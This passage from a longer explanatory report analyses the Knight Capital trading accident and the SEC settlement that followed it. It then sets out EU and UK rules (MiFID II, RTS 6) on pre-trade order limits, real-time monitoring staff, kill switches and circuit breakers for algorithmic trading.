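Knight had spent more than a year reviewing its compliance with the Market Access Rule. Before the rule took effect in July 2011, compliance, business and technology staff met to assess the firm's controls. They listed the controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight complied. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop an order. They also kept too little documentation for later reviewers to notice these gaps.

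The written description of the controls, which the rule requires, was never complete:

| Date | State of the description |
|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | A list of systems and some of the controls |
| September 2011 | A narrative, wrong in places, that left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of Knight's orders |
| January 2012 | A revised draft that covered parts of that group but omitted the Lead Market Making desk and other important systems |
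| March 2012 | Still missing key systems when the chief executive signed the yearly certificate |
| July 2012 | The Lead Market Making desk added |

Staff spent so much time finding and correcting errors in the description that it delayed their evaluation of the controls.

Knight adopted written procedures for its regular reviews in August 2011. A senior manager from each business had to approve the work, and a compliance analyst had to check it twice a year. But some staff thought that some of the procedures required them to judge whether a control was good enough, while others thought they only had to confirm it existed. The procedure for judging whether the controls were reasonable did not cover firm-wide capital limits or duplicate orders, the two things that went wrong in August 2012.

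Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery, the Lead Market Making desk kept using the test data when trading began on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. These repairs were sensible, but Knight should also have asked whether a different system could send bad orders for a different reason. The SEC found that Knight generally reacted to such events by preventing the exact same problem from recurring.

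The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but the rule requires a statement that the controls and procedures do comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive believed the firm complied. He had received a report with supporting certificates from eight senior employees. These certificates contained a similar error, and all eight employees also believed the firm complied.

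The certificate's faulty wording is the least troubling part, because a correctly worded one would have been false and the chief executive would apparently have signed it in good faith. Nine people vouched for the controls based on reviews that had never covered what would happen if the router failed. Their signatures were evidence that the reviews had taken place, but little evidence that the controls would work.

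### The penalty

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost on the trades. The SEC also censured the firm and ordered it to commit no further violations. The charges included breaches of short-sale rules, because the router had sent many short sales without marking them as short or checking that Knight could borrow the shares. The SEC called the violations wilful, which in US securities law means only that a firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know it was breaking a rule.

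The more demanding part of the settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant at its own expense. The consultant would review Knight's order routers, its incident procedures, and how it developed and installed software, and would check whether its capital limits automatically blocked orders. Knight could propose alternatives to a recommendation, but if they could not agree, it had to follow the consultant's recommendation. The consultant then had to certify that the controls were reasonably designed and return within 180 days to review how they were working. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without SEC staff approval.

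According to the SEC's announcement (2013), Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC unit that brought the case, said that brokers should ask what would happen if any component in any of their systems malfunctioned, and what would limit the harm. That is a much better question than whether the existing controls work as intended, and Knight's reviewers could have asked it without predicting anything about Power Peg.

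### Explanations of the accident

The SEC listed several simple steps that could have averted the accident, such as a second check of the installation, retesting Power Peg in 2005, and including the e-mails in Knight's monitoring. John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large web systems, objected to this kind of reasoning in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013). He argued that a list of what people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. He wanted to know what had made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code, whether staff had received such e-mails before, and what had led the team to remove the new code.

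Allspaw also thought that the outcome had influenced how people judged Knight's controls. The same controls had been in place the day before, and people might have thought the firm more prudent if it had lost $1,000. Somebody has nearly always ignored warning signs before an accident, but people also ignore them on many days when nothing goes wrong.

A reader who signed as JC replied in the comments on Kitchen Soap that hindsight had little to do with it. The SEC had required automatic limits at the connection to the market nearly two years before the accident, and Knight's router did not have them. JC is more convincing on this point, because Knight could have discovered on any day in 2012 that its systems could not enforce a firm-wide capital limit. Allspaw's objection is stronger for the e-mails, since a firm's systems may produce thousands of routine messages and only the accident made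 these 97 stand out.

He was also right that the SEC's job was to establish which rules Knight had broken. In US aviation, one body regulates airlines and another investigates crashes, but electronic trading has no separate investigator. A proposal in the HKS Student Policy Review would borrow another practice from aviation and have trading firms report mistakes in installing critical software, even when the mistakes do no damage. Other firms might have learned from such reports how often installers miss a server, which they could not learn from Knight's case alone.

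Academic work on the case draws mostly on older research into industrial accidents. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that people do not expect or cannot see, and are so tightly coupled that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safety measures may not help, because they add complexity.

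Much of what happened at Knight fits the theory. A change made in 2005 interacted with a flag reused in 2012, and going back to the previous version, normally a safety measure, spread the fault to seven more servers. But the outcome was less inevitable than the theory can make it sound. Some fault in the router was probably bound to occur, but a hard block on the 33 Account would have stopped the trading within seconds whatever the fault was, without anyone needing to understand Power Peg.

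Baxter and Cartlidge apply the "ironies of automation", an idea the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge developed from aviation and process industries such as steel and chemicals. Automation leaves people to watch a system that rarely fails, which they do badly because attention to an unchanging display tends to fade within about half an hour. It also deprives them of routine practice, so their skills are rusty in the rare emergency when they need them most. Baxter and Cartlidge were wrong about the cause of Knight's failure, but this part of their argument does not depend on that cause. Knight's staff had to diagnose a function that had been out of use for nine years, using a monitor that was running late, while the firm lost about $10 million a minute.

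Paul Scharre, who writes about military technology, uses Knight as a warning about autonomous weapons in his book *Army of None*. In a passage that AI and Faith quotes, he blames the disaster on developers who neglected to install a kill switch, and describes a system in which people had no ability to intervene. That description is too strong, because people did intervene, made things worse for a time, and eventually stopped the trading. The passage also suggests that a kill switch would have been enough, but Knight's staff would still have needed to know when to use it.

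*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre's earlier study of military systems for the think tank CNAS, offers a more useful idea, "damage potential", meaning the harm a system could do before anyone corrects it. It depends partly on the system's speed and on the delay before people act. At Knight, a cap on the position would have limited the harm at any speed, while better alerts and a rule for disconnecting the system would have shortened the delay.

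The shortest realistic delay is uncertain. Min and Borch interviewed people at 141 institutions and spent time at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm that took unusual care over reliability. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both transatlantic cables that Tyler used to monitor its trading in Chicago. Trading continued normally because the firm's server was in the exchange's data centre. Staff learned of the lost connection from an automatic alert, and the head of trading took charge under an existing written procedure. He tried a slower monitoring tool, decided it was not good enough, and used the kill switch.

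The whole process took almost 30 minutes. Min and Borch point out that most firms would probably have responded much faster to a critical failure, so the comparison with Knight's 45 minutes is loose. But Tyler had an alert, a named person in charge and a written procedure, all of which Knight lacked, and still took far longer than the 30 seconds estimated above to decide to stop.

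## The European rules on order limits and monitoring staff

Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, and it relied mainly on its technology staff to handle the emergency. EU law is more specific than the US Market Access Rule about limits and staff. It lists the automatic limits a firm must apply to its orders and requires people from two separate parts of the firm to monitor the trading.

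### A general duty and its details

Article 17(1) of MiFID II requires a firm engaged in algorithmic trading to have effective systems and controls, suited to its business, so that its trading systems are resilient, have enough capacity and work within appropriate limits. The controls must also keep the systems from sending mistaken orders, contributing to a disorderly market or being used for market abuse. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, has matching rules in its handbook.

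The term "appropriate" limits is vague, so the EU put the details in RTS 6, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). RTS 6 is a regulation, so it applies directly in every EU country, whereas MiFID II is a directive that each country writes into its own law. RTS 6 contains few numbers. Besides the five-second deadline for alerts, it requires yearly stress tests at twice the busiest level of the previous six months. Like the US rule, it gives no figure for any order limit.

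The rules apply to investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading, and to banks when they use it to provide investment services. They also apply to some firms that are members of a trading venue but don't need authorisation under MiFID II. A firm that lets clients send orders under its trading code must comply even if it does no algorithmic trading itself, because its clients may be trading algorithmically.

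Firms that trade only by hand fall outside RTS 6, but a typing error can disrupt a market even without an algorithm. ESMA still expects these firms to guard against mistaken orders, under more general rules on how firms organise themselves.

ESMA explained how it interprets these rules in a February 2026 briefing. A 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets led to the briefing. ESMA and national regulators spent part of 2024 examining firms' pre-trade controls and found that most firms had them, but ran them in very different ways and not always robustly.

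The briefing is not binding. National regulators can depart from it without explaining why, which they cannot do with ESMA's formal guidelines. A firm breaks the law only if it breaches MiFID II, RTS 6 or the national rules that implement them. But ESMA encourages regulators to use the briefing when they authorise and inspect firms, and some have passed it on, including the Central Bank of Ireland in April 2026 with its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A firm that disagrees with ESMA would therefore be wise to prepare to explain why.

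### Why a trader's approval does not change the category

ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer sets even one of an order's parameters, including whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. In its view, these rules therefore still apply when a person approves every order, although the directive uses the phrase "limited or no human intervention".

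The pension fund's sale would therefore remain algorithmic even if the trader clicked to approve all 500 child orders, because software chose when to send them.

This reading gives the words about human intervention little effect, and a firm could challenge it in court because the briefing does not bind judges. But ESMA has the stronger practical argument, because the danger comes from the parameters the computer chose. A trader who approves hundreds of orders in an afternoon is unlikely to recalculate many of those parameters.

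An activity can still fall outside some of the rules if a person does the work instead of approving it. For example, RTS 6 exempts an algorithm from its testing requirements if the algorithm only decides what to buy or sell and people execute all its orders by hand.

The rules apply if a program fills in the order form and waits for the trader to click, but not if it suggests a share and the trader works out and types the order. In practice, a busy trader may give both orders about the same amount of thought.

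### The limits in Article 15

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five kinds of pre-trade control. The examples in the table use the pension fund's sale of one million shares at about €20 each.

| Control | What it does | Example of an error it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside set price bounds, both one by one and over a period | The software offers shares at €2 |
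| Maximum order value | Keeps orders with an uncommonly large value off the market | The trader sends ten million shares as one order, worth €200 million |
| Maximum order volume | Keeps orders for an uncommonly large quantity off the market | The trader sends ten million shares at €0.20, an order worth only €2 million |
| Message limit | Caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations that the firm sends | The software cancels and resends the same child order thousands of times |
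| Repeated execution throttle | Disables the trading system after a strategy has run a set number of times | The software starts the whole sale again each time it finishes |

Value and volume limits overlap, but each can catch orders the other misses. A huge order can pass the value limit if its price is mistyped too low, and an order for a modest number of very expensive shares can pass the volume limit despite its high total value.

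The throttle is the only control in this list for which Article 15 expressly requires a designated member of staff to switch the system back on before trading can resume. That person has time to investigate because the software cannot trade in the meantime, whereas Knight's engineers had to look for their fault while the router was still sending orders.

How well the throttle works depends on what a firm counts as one strategy. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a trading objective through one or more algorithms. It worries that some firms treat trading across many instruments and markets as a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands. ESMA is mainly concerned with testing and with tracing bad behaviour to its source, but a firm that divided one strategy into a thousand could also give each piece its own throttle, which would allow far more repetitions in total.

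The controls apply to every order, however small, that a firm sends to a trading venue. They also cover the quotes of market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, because anyone can trade against a quote as soon as it appears. A firm may not rely on the venue's checks alone. It must count each order toward its limits immediately, as under the US rule.

Article 15 also requires limits on market and credit risk. A firm should base these on its capital, strategy, risk tolerance and experience, including how long it has traded with algorithms and how much it relies on outside suppliers. It must automatically block any order that could breach the firm's own risk thresholds. Where appropriate, these controls must cover exposure to a single client, instrument, trader or desk, or across the whole firm.

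Knight's 33 Account had a $2 million limit that no system enforced. A firm could not treat an unenforced limit as a control under RTS 6. It would have to connect the limit to an automatic block or explain which other block served the same purpose.

ESMA expects a firm to have each kind of control for each instrument it trades with algorithms. The firm may leave out a control that is irrelevant or whose purpose another control already serves, but it has to justify the omission in its yearly self-assessment.

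RTS 6 sets no figures, so firms set their own limits. ESMA wants them to use a documented method, based on quantitative data, that accounts for factors such as the type of trading, the instrument's price, and how easily it trades. A limit suited to a heavily traded bank share could be far too loose for a small company's shares. Firms should also test their controls before using them, after a major change to the algorithm that runs them, and after any incident that suggests they have failed.

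ESMA also expects firms to keep statistics on how often each control triggers. These could help show whether a limit has any effect in practice. A price collar that has not triggered for two years may be well chosen, or it may be so wide that no plausible error would reach it. One that triggers fifty times a day probably blocks many legitimate orders, and staff will come to see each block as a nuisance. The count alone is not enough to judge a limit, but firms can use it to decide which limits to examine.

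### Hard blocks, soft blocks and the exception

RTS 6 requires mechanisms that block or cancel orders, and ESMA reads this as making hard blocks compulsory. Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them. RTS 6 itself does not use the terms "hard block" and "soft block".

A soft block uses the same criteria as a hard block but has a lower threshold. Suppose the bank sets a soft block at €15 million and a hard block at €50 million for parent orders in the pension fund's shares. The trader gets a warning for the correct €20 million order and confirms the order, while the hard block stops the mistyped €200 million order.

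These settings would suit a desk that rarely handles orders above €15 million, because traders who saw frequent warnings would come to treat them as routine. ESMA allows firms to let the desk or even individual traders set the soft thresholds, but then expects the firm to train them to choose sensible ones. It would prefer risk and compliance staff to be involved.

ESMA wants soft blocks to be visible to the staff who monitor live trading as well as to the trader, and wants repeated triggers to alert those staff. Ten confirmed warnings in a minute may be the first sign of a malfunction or of a trader in difficulty, though a single one means little.

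Trading, risk management and compliance staff should set the hard limits together, with help from IT, and document how they did it. ESMA wants firms to write the limits into the algorithm's code where possible. This makes the limits harder for traders to change, but it may also make a wrong limit slower to correct.

Article 15(6) allows a firm to submit an order that its controls have blocked, for example if the fund really does want to sell ten million shares. The firm may do this only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated individual must authorise it. ESMA also wants a thorough review of the limit first.

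This process is one of the better opportunities for human supervision in RTS 6, because the order waits, at least two people besides the trader can be involved, and they have a narrow question to answer. But Article 15(6) does not expressly require them to record what they checked. Without such a record, the firm could later prove that the right people approved the order, but not that they thought about it before approving it.

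### Counting child orders against the parent

Besides limits on each parent and child order, ESMA expects a check on the running total of the child orders. In the pension fund's sale, 500 child orders of 2,000 shares add up to the full million, so the check should refuse the next one, even if it looks reasonable by itself. ESMA says the purpose is to avoid loops in the algorithm, and Power Peg's failure fits that description.

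The check should add the shares already sold to those still on offer. Software often cancels a child order that has found no buyer and sends another at a new price, so a check that added up every order sent would stop a legitimate order too early. ESMA leaves the counting method to firms. The count should also run separately from the algorithm it checks, since a change to the code can disconnect the count, as happened with Power Peg.

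A cumulative check limits how much the software sells but not how fast. The mutual fund's algorithm in the flash crash of 2010 would have passed such a check, because it sold only what it had been told to sell. The price collar is more useful here, because RTS 6 requires it to work over a period as well as for each order. A firm could measure price changes from the start of the sale, as FINRA suggests in the US.

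### The people who monitor

Article 16 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time whenever it is sending orders. The staff look for signs of disorderly trading, including patterns across several markets or products. They must monitor trading by clients under the firm's code as well as the firm's own trading.

The trader in charge of the algorithm knows the strategy best and should notice odd behaviour soonest, but may have profits at stake and hope that a problem will correct itself. The risk management function, or another independent risk control function, must also monitor the algorithm. Risk staff usually understand the strategy less well but have less reason to delay acting on a problem.

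Independence means that the risk staff do not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA adds that they should have the powers, tools and procedures to do so, and should not take part directly in the trader's business. It does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, and it does not think an IT department has what it needs to challenge a trader.

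Knight would have done badly on this test. Engineers are the right people to find a bug, but someone else may need to decide to stop trading while they look for it.

The firm's regulator, the trading venues and any firm that clears its trades must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm has to test its contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. NYSE officials contacted Knight within minutes of the open, but the trading went on for most of an hour, so the person who answers also needs to be able to stop the trading or know who can.

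The firm must have a process for acting as soon as possible after an alert, which may include an orderly withdrawal from the market. Withdrawal should be orderly because a firm that stops abruptly may be left holding large positions or may remove quotes the market depended on. Article 12 separately requires kill functionality for emergencies.

ESMA expects written procedures for specific situations, such as when a throttle has triggered or a hard block keeps triggering. The response should be proportionate to the potential disruption.

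Article 3 requires a firm to employ enough people with the skills to manage its algorithms and sufficient technical knowledge of the systems, the trading strategies, the methods of monitoring and testing, and the firm's legal obligations. The firm must specify the skills it needs, keep its staff's skills up to date through training, and evaluate them regularly. New staff may acquire the skills after they join, and the article sets no deadline.

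Risk and compliance staff need sufficient knowledge of algorithmic trading, the skill to follow up automatic alerts, and the authority to challenge the people responsible for an algorithm. Authority is perhaps the hardest of these to verify, because an organisation chart may show that a junior risk officer can question a senior trader without showing whether anyone has ever done so successfully.

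RTS 6 does not specify how many monitoring staff are enough, or how many algorithms one person may watch. ESMA accepts that the resources should vary with the volume and type of trading. This is reasonable, because one person could probably follow twenty slow and similar algorithms more easily than two complicated ones. Without a fixed number, however, understaffing is difficult to prove before something goes wrong. A regulator could still work out how long each person had for each alert by comparing the number of alerts in a busy hour with the number of people on duty.

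### What the five seconds measure

Article 16(5) requires systems to generate real-time alerts within five seconds of "the relevant event". A system meets this deadline once the alert appears, even if no one is looking at it.

The regulation does not define the relevant event, so somebody chooses the alert threshold long before an emergency, and that choice can matter more than the five-second deadline. At the average rate at which Knight's position grew, an alert tied to its $2 million limit would have appeared within six seconds of the first bad order. An alert tied to a $100 million position could have appeared 46 seconds after that order and still met the deadline, because the position would not have reached $100 million until about the 41st second.

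The European Commission set no numerical time limit for human responses. Monitoring staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must be able to act "as soon as possible" after an alert. The introduction to RTS 6 states that alerts should be as close to instantaneous as technology allows, while the action that follows should be as quick as is reasonable given the efficiency and cost of the people and systems involved. The firm may therefore consider expense when it decides how quickly its staff can react, and it does not need a person standing by for each algorithm.

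The faulty algorithm in the SEC's hypothetical example sends $6 million of orders a second, so it could send $30 million in the five seconds before an EU alert has to appear. If a person then took 30 seconds to decide what to do, the algorithm would send another $180 million. The limits in Article 15 have to contain the damage during those 35 seconds.

A fixed deadline for staff would be easier to enforce, because a regulator could compare alert and response times and count the late responses. But the time needed to respond well varies a great deal. Cancelling one algorithm's orders may take a few seconds' thought, while cutting off a hundred clients deserves more. Staff with a 30-second target might also learn to acknowledge alerts before thinking about them.

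A firm can avoid much of this problem by setting its own targets for different kinds of alert and recording whether its staff meet them. The useful times to record are when the alert appeared, when someone opened it, when someone decided what to do, and when the trading changed. RTS 6 sets a time limit only for the alert to appear.

### Outside software and clients' orders

Many firms trade with software that another company wrote. Under Article 4, the firm remains fully responsible for its obligations, even if the supplier is at fault, and must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet them.

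ESMA accepts that a firm may lack direct control over a supplier's system and be unable to meet some technical requirements itself. In that case, the firm can require the supplier by contract to meet them. Such a contract may help the firm recover losses later, but it does not help anyone stop an algorithm while it is trading. This is probably why ESMA also wants the firm to be able to monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent or help. The firm should also take part in setting the limits, because the supplier does not know how much risk the firm is willing to bear.

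Article 16 allows a third party to do the independent monitoring. But if a firm has outsourced its risk management, even to another company in the same group, ESMA requires it to keep a designated internal function that helps to set the pre-trade controls. Otherwise ESMA would consider the firm in breach of MiFID II's general rules on outsourcing.

When one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading, so that firm must comply with RTS 6. If both are investment firms trading with algorithms, both are responsible. If the algorithm comes from a company outside the EU that isn't authorised in the EU, the EU firm alone is responsible.

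The strictest rules cover direct electronic access, in which a client sends orders to a venue under the firm's trading code. Much as in the US, the client's orders must always pass through controls that the firm sets and only the firm may change. These controls must be separate from any that the client runs. RTS 6 permits sponsored access, the arrangement that gave rise to "naked" access in the US, but requires limits as strict as those on other clients.

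If the client is an EU investment firm, it answers to its own regulator for its algorithms, and the firm providing access is also responsible. If the client is not subject to MiFID II, only the provider is responsible. Before granting access, the provider must examine the client's strategies, controls, monitoring and disciplinary history. It must then reassess the client's systems every year, as thoroughly as the risk requires.

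Monitoring a client is harder than monitoring one's own algorithm because the provider's staff see the client's orders but may not know what the strategy is meant to do. A sudden burst of selling could be a fault or a deliberate decision. Under RTS 6, the provider should know enough about the client's intentions and abilities to judge which it is. The provider must also be able to stop a client's orders and identify the client's individual traders and desks, which should tell staff whom to contact.

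Article 21 requires the provider to record the alerts its monitoring systems generate and any changes it makes to its filters. Article 16 has no equivalent requirement for a firm's own trading. Firms may well keep such records anyway, perhaps because of other rules, but it is odd that the explicit duty covers only clients' algorithms. An investigator would want to see the alert log early on after an accident like Knight's.

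### The UK version

The UK has changed its version of RTS 6 very little. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation) (Organisational Requirements) Instrument 2025* (2025), in force since 23 October 2025, amended two paragraphs of Article 9, which covers the yearly self-assessment. It mainly replaced a reference to another EU regulation with a reference to the FCA's handbook.

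The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, updated the same article for the firms it authorises. *The Technical Standards (Revocation of MiFID Org Regulation) (Consequential Amendments) Instrument 2025* (2025) contains the changes. Neither regulator changed the articles on staffing, outsourcing, order limits or real-time monitoring.

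Both changes came from a larger project in which the UK revoked the other EU regulation and moved its contents into the regulators' own rules. The FCA's *The MiFID Organisational Regulation* (2025) describes the transfer as changing neither policy nor scope. A UK firm therefore still has five seconds to generate its alerts and needs an independent function to monitor its algorithms. ESMA's briefing interprets articles that the UK has kept, but it is not addressed to UK regulators.

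In *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026), published in March, the UK's FCA committed to keep monitoring firms' use of algorithms and to review its conduct rules for wholesale markets. In July it opened a consultation, *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026), mainly about the publication of prices and trades and about outages at trading venues. It aims to finalise those rules in the first half of 2027. As of late 2026, the UK appears to have amended its version of RTS 6 without replacing it.

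## Kill switches and market halts

Order limits and monitoring will sometimes fail to prevent a malfunction, and somebody must then stop the trading. Article 12 of RTS 6 covers the most urgent part of this by requiring kill functionality, which is the ability to immediately cancel unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues the firm connects to. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients who trade through the firm.

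The European Commission did not define "immediately" in seconds. Article 12 also does not specify when a firm should use the power, or whether a person or a preset threshold should trigger it.

A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. This determines how selective a kill switch can be. If one of a bank's 40 algorithms malfunctions and staff can identify its orders, they can cancel those and let the other 39 keep trading. Otherwise they must cancel everything, including the orders of clients unconnected with the fault, or lose time searching. Staff will probably act sooner if they don't have to stop all of the firm's trading.

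### What a kill switch leaves behind

Suppose the bank's algorithm has sold 600,000 of the pension fund's million shares and has two child orders waiting for buyers. Someone presses the kill switch, and this cancels both orders. The algorithm still has 400,000 shares to sell, so it may send another order. To prevent that, staff must also stop the algorithm or cut its connection. If they stop the algorithm without cancelling the two waiting orders, those orders may still trade.

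Neither step brings back the 600,000 shares already sold.

Article 14 of RTS 6 requires a firm to have a policy on using its kill functionality, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system, and another way to manage the orders and positions that remain. The firm must be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading conditions. Article 17 requires it to assess its exposure continuously and to be able to calculate that exposure in real time, so after a shutdown staff should at least know the firm's remaining exposure.

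Knight had no procedure for disconnecting its router. Cancelling open orders would have achieved little by itself, because Power Peg kept sending new ones. In 2022, a Citigroup trader tried repeatedly to cancel an order, but cancelling could not undo completed sales.

### Stops outside the firm

A firm's own kill switch may fail along with the rest of its systems, so trading venues can stop that firm from trading too. They can also halt trading for all participants.

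| Safeguard | What it stops | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| EU venue's kill function | One firm's unexecuted orders on that venue | Usually a person, through a request or a suspension |
| Nasdaq's kill switch | One firm's open and new orders under one identifier | A threshold that the firm presets |
| NYSE's risk tools | A group of one firm's orders | A person at the firm, or a threshold that the firm presets |
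| Cancel on disconnect | One firm's open orders on that venue | The loss of the connection |
| Circuit breaker | Everyone's trading in a share or a whole market | A threshold set in advance for the market |

In the EU, the technical standard for trading venues, known as RTS 7, requires a venue to be able to cancel a firm's unexecuted orders when the firm asks because a technical fault keeps it from deleting them itself, when the order book contains duplicates sent by mistake, or when the venue or a regulator has suspended the firm. The European Commission also requires venues to be able to suspend a firm or a single trader on their own initiative, or when the firm, its clearing firm or a regulator asks.

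US exchanges had some of these tools before Knight's failure. In *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, Clark and Ranjan (2011) describe interviews that Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago staff held with managers at five exchanges. Three of the exchanges offered some kind of kill button, though not always to every firm, and two of those three let firms set limits that would trigger it automatically. Firms could also phone an exchange and ask its staff to cancel orders.

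After the Knight Capital incident, exchanges worked with each other and with FINRA on a standard kill switch. Nasdaq's free, optional version became available in March 2014. According to a notice from the SEC (2014), a firm sets a daily limit for each identifier it trades under, and Nasdaq e-mails a warning when completed trades reach 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95% of that limit. Once they exceed it, Nasdaq accepts no new orders under that identifier and cancels the firm's open ones, apart from some orders for the opening and closing auctions. To resume, the firm must explain to Nasdaq's staff why the switch was triggered and why it is safe to continue.

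This switch counts trades only after they happen, so it is a backstop to the checks that the Market Access Rule requires. It also counts only trades on Nasdaq. The limit applies to "net" exposure, which suggests that sales offset purchases, although the rule itself refers only to the value of executed orders. If sales offset purchases, the switch would have been slow to catch a failure like Knight's, in which purchases and short sales differed by only about $350 million.

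The New York Stock Exchange and its sister exchange NYSE MKT chose a more flexible design. The SEC (2013) notice for NYSE MKT describes optional tools that let a firm sort its orders into groups and block or cancel a group in bulk. Automatic blocking at limits set by the firm would follow later. This design and Nasdaq's took effect when the exchanges filed them, without an SEC approval order. The SEC (2015) did approve a kill switch for Nasdaq's options market, and received no comment letters.

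Cancel on disconnect withdraws a firm's orders when the firm loses its connection to the venue and can no longer withdraw them itself. All five exchanges in Clark and Ranjan's study offered it, but four made it optional, and two let firms keep their orders in the market after a disconnection. EU venues must require their members to test it before connecting a new system or substantially updating one. Cancel on disconnect would probably not have helped Tyler Capital in 2017, because the severed cables cut its staff off from the exchange but left its server connected.

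### Circuit breakers and cancelled trades

A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone, whoever caused the problem. For example, a venue might stop trading in a share for five minutes once its price has moved 10% from its recent average. RTS 7 requires venues to run automatic circuit breakers throughout trading hours, test them periodically, and have a procedure for overriding their settings by hand. Venues don't have to publish the exact settings. RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to alert its staff if the firm's algorithm triggers a circuit breaker.

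The flash crash of 2010 gave mixed evidence about halts. Prices recovered after CME's five-second pause in futures trading, but pauses on the New York Stock Exchange did nothing to calm the market, according to Min and Borch. One likely reason is that the futures traded on a single exchange, while the shares traded on many, so orders could go to other exchanges. Five seconds was too short for people to diagnose the problem, so the pause presumably helped by giving buyers' orders time to arrive.

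US regulators strengthened circuit breakers after the crash. By 2016, sharp price falls triggered a handful of them on an average day, and on one day in August 2015 they triggered more than 1,000, according to the CNAS study in which Paul Scharre introduced the idea of damage potential.

Venues can sometimes undo trades as well. RTS 7 requires them to be able to cancel transactions when their own systems malfunction, and to publish a policy on cancellations. Some US exchanges in Clark and Ranjan's study cancelled trades that an out-of-control algorithm had made, others preferred to adjust the price, and sometimes an exchange let the trades stand. Firms had 8 to 30 minutes to report an error, depending on the exchange and product.

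### Reasons to hesitate

Stopping an algorithm can lose a firm money. Many firms hold positions that offset each other, such as shares in one market and futures in another. Suppose an algorithm has bought €10 million of shares and is about to sell €10 million of futures on them when someone presses the kill switch. The firm now loses €100,000 for every 1% that the shares fall, a risk it did not intend to take. A venue causes the same problem if it cancels only one of two offsetting trades.

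A firm that stops trading may also hurt other traders, because it withdraws its offers to buy and sell. During the flash crash, a fault at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the exchange's price data on the public feed by more than 20 seconds on average for several shares. Its direct feed to trading firms was only about 8 milliseconds late. Many firms compare the two feeds to check for errors, and their systems stopped automatically when the prices differed. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but it left fewer buyers in a falling market.

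The staffs of the two US regulators thought that these pauses did not play a dominant role in the crash, but later researchers cited by Min and Borch consider them critical. Min and Borch suggest stronger obligations on market makers to keep trading in turbulent periods. The standard agreement on the London Stock Exchange's derivatives market, for example, requires market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day. But Min and Borch accept that firms would still need to be able to use their kill switches.

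False alarms are particularly hard for venues to avoid. A huge sale on one exchange may be one side of a hedge, and staff at share and options exchanges told Clark and Ranjan that they could not see whether a firm had bought the same amount elsewhere. If an exchange cut off a firm that was hedging, it could create the exposure it was trying to prevent.

Firms may also be reluctant to stop their own trading. At an SEC meeting on trading technology in October 2012, two months after Knight's failure, participants spent much of the time discussing kill switches. They generally supported letting exchanges cut off a firm that threatened the market. But Lou Steinberg of the broker TD Ameritrade expected firms to be "reluctant to systemically cut themselves off from the market". The worry was that firms would set thresholds that did not trigger when needed.

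The Chicago interviews had already supported this concern. Staff at one exchange that let market makers set their own pre-trade limits thought most had set them too high to give any protection. This is one exchange's view from 2011, and it concerns order limits rather than kill switches, but firms that set their own kill-switch thresholds face the same temptation to set them too high.

Deciding to press the kill switch can be harder when a malfunction is making money. Min and Borch found that trading firms routinely press it when losses become excessive. A profitable malfunction has no losses to prompt this, and a trader who stops it may have to explain the lost profit. People plausibly wait longer to stop a profitable malfunction, though these interviews did not measure that.

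### Deciding in advance

Malfunctions are common enough that firms should expect to face this decision. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) summarises more than 30 interviews across the industry. Two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money, two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange had had at least one out-of-control algorithm. One firm had two, the second caused by a bug introduced while fixing the first. One exchange admitted it could not detect an algorithm that built up a position slowly without moving the price much.

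With a preset threshold, nobody has to find the courage to act during an emergency. In WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?*, former high-frequency trader David Lauer goes further, arguing that computers must monitor computers because people cannot keep up with such complex systems. He is right about speed, but whoever sets the threshold may have the same reasons as a human supervisor to avoid interrupting profitable trading.

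Staged warnings such as Nasdaq's give staff a little time to use their judgement before the automatic stop. If a firm set a limit of $100 million and its trades grew as fast as Knight's position did on average, the first warning would come after about 20 seconds and the stop about 20 seconds later. The warnings also arrive by e-mail, and Knight's staff overlooked 97 messages sent that way.

Selective switches and sensible thresholds would make false alarms less disruptive, but someone still needs the authority to act when no threshold has been reached. Tyler's head of trading had that authority in 2017 and used it even though the algorithm was trading normally. Staff recorded the decisions in an incident report. When the network returned about twelve hours later, they checked the system and reconciled every order.

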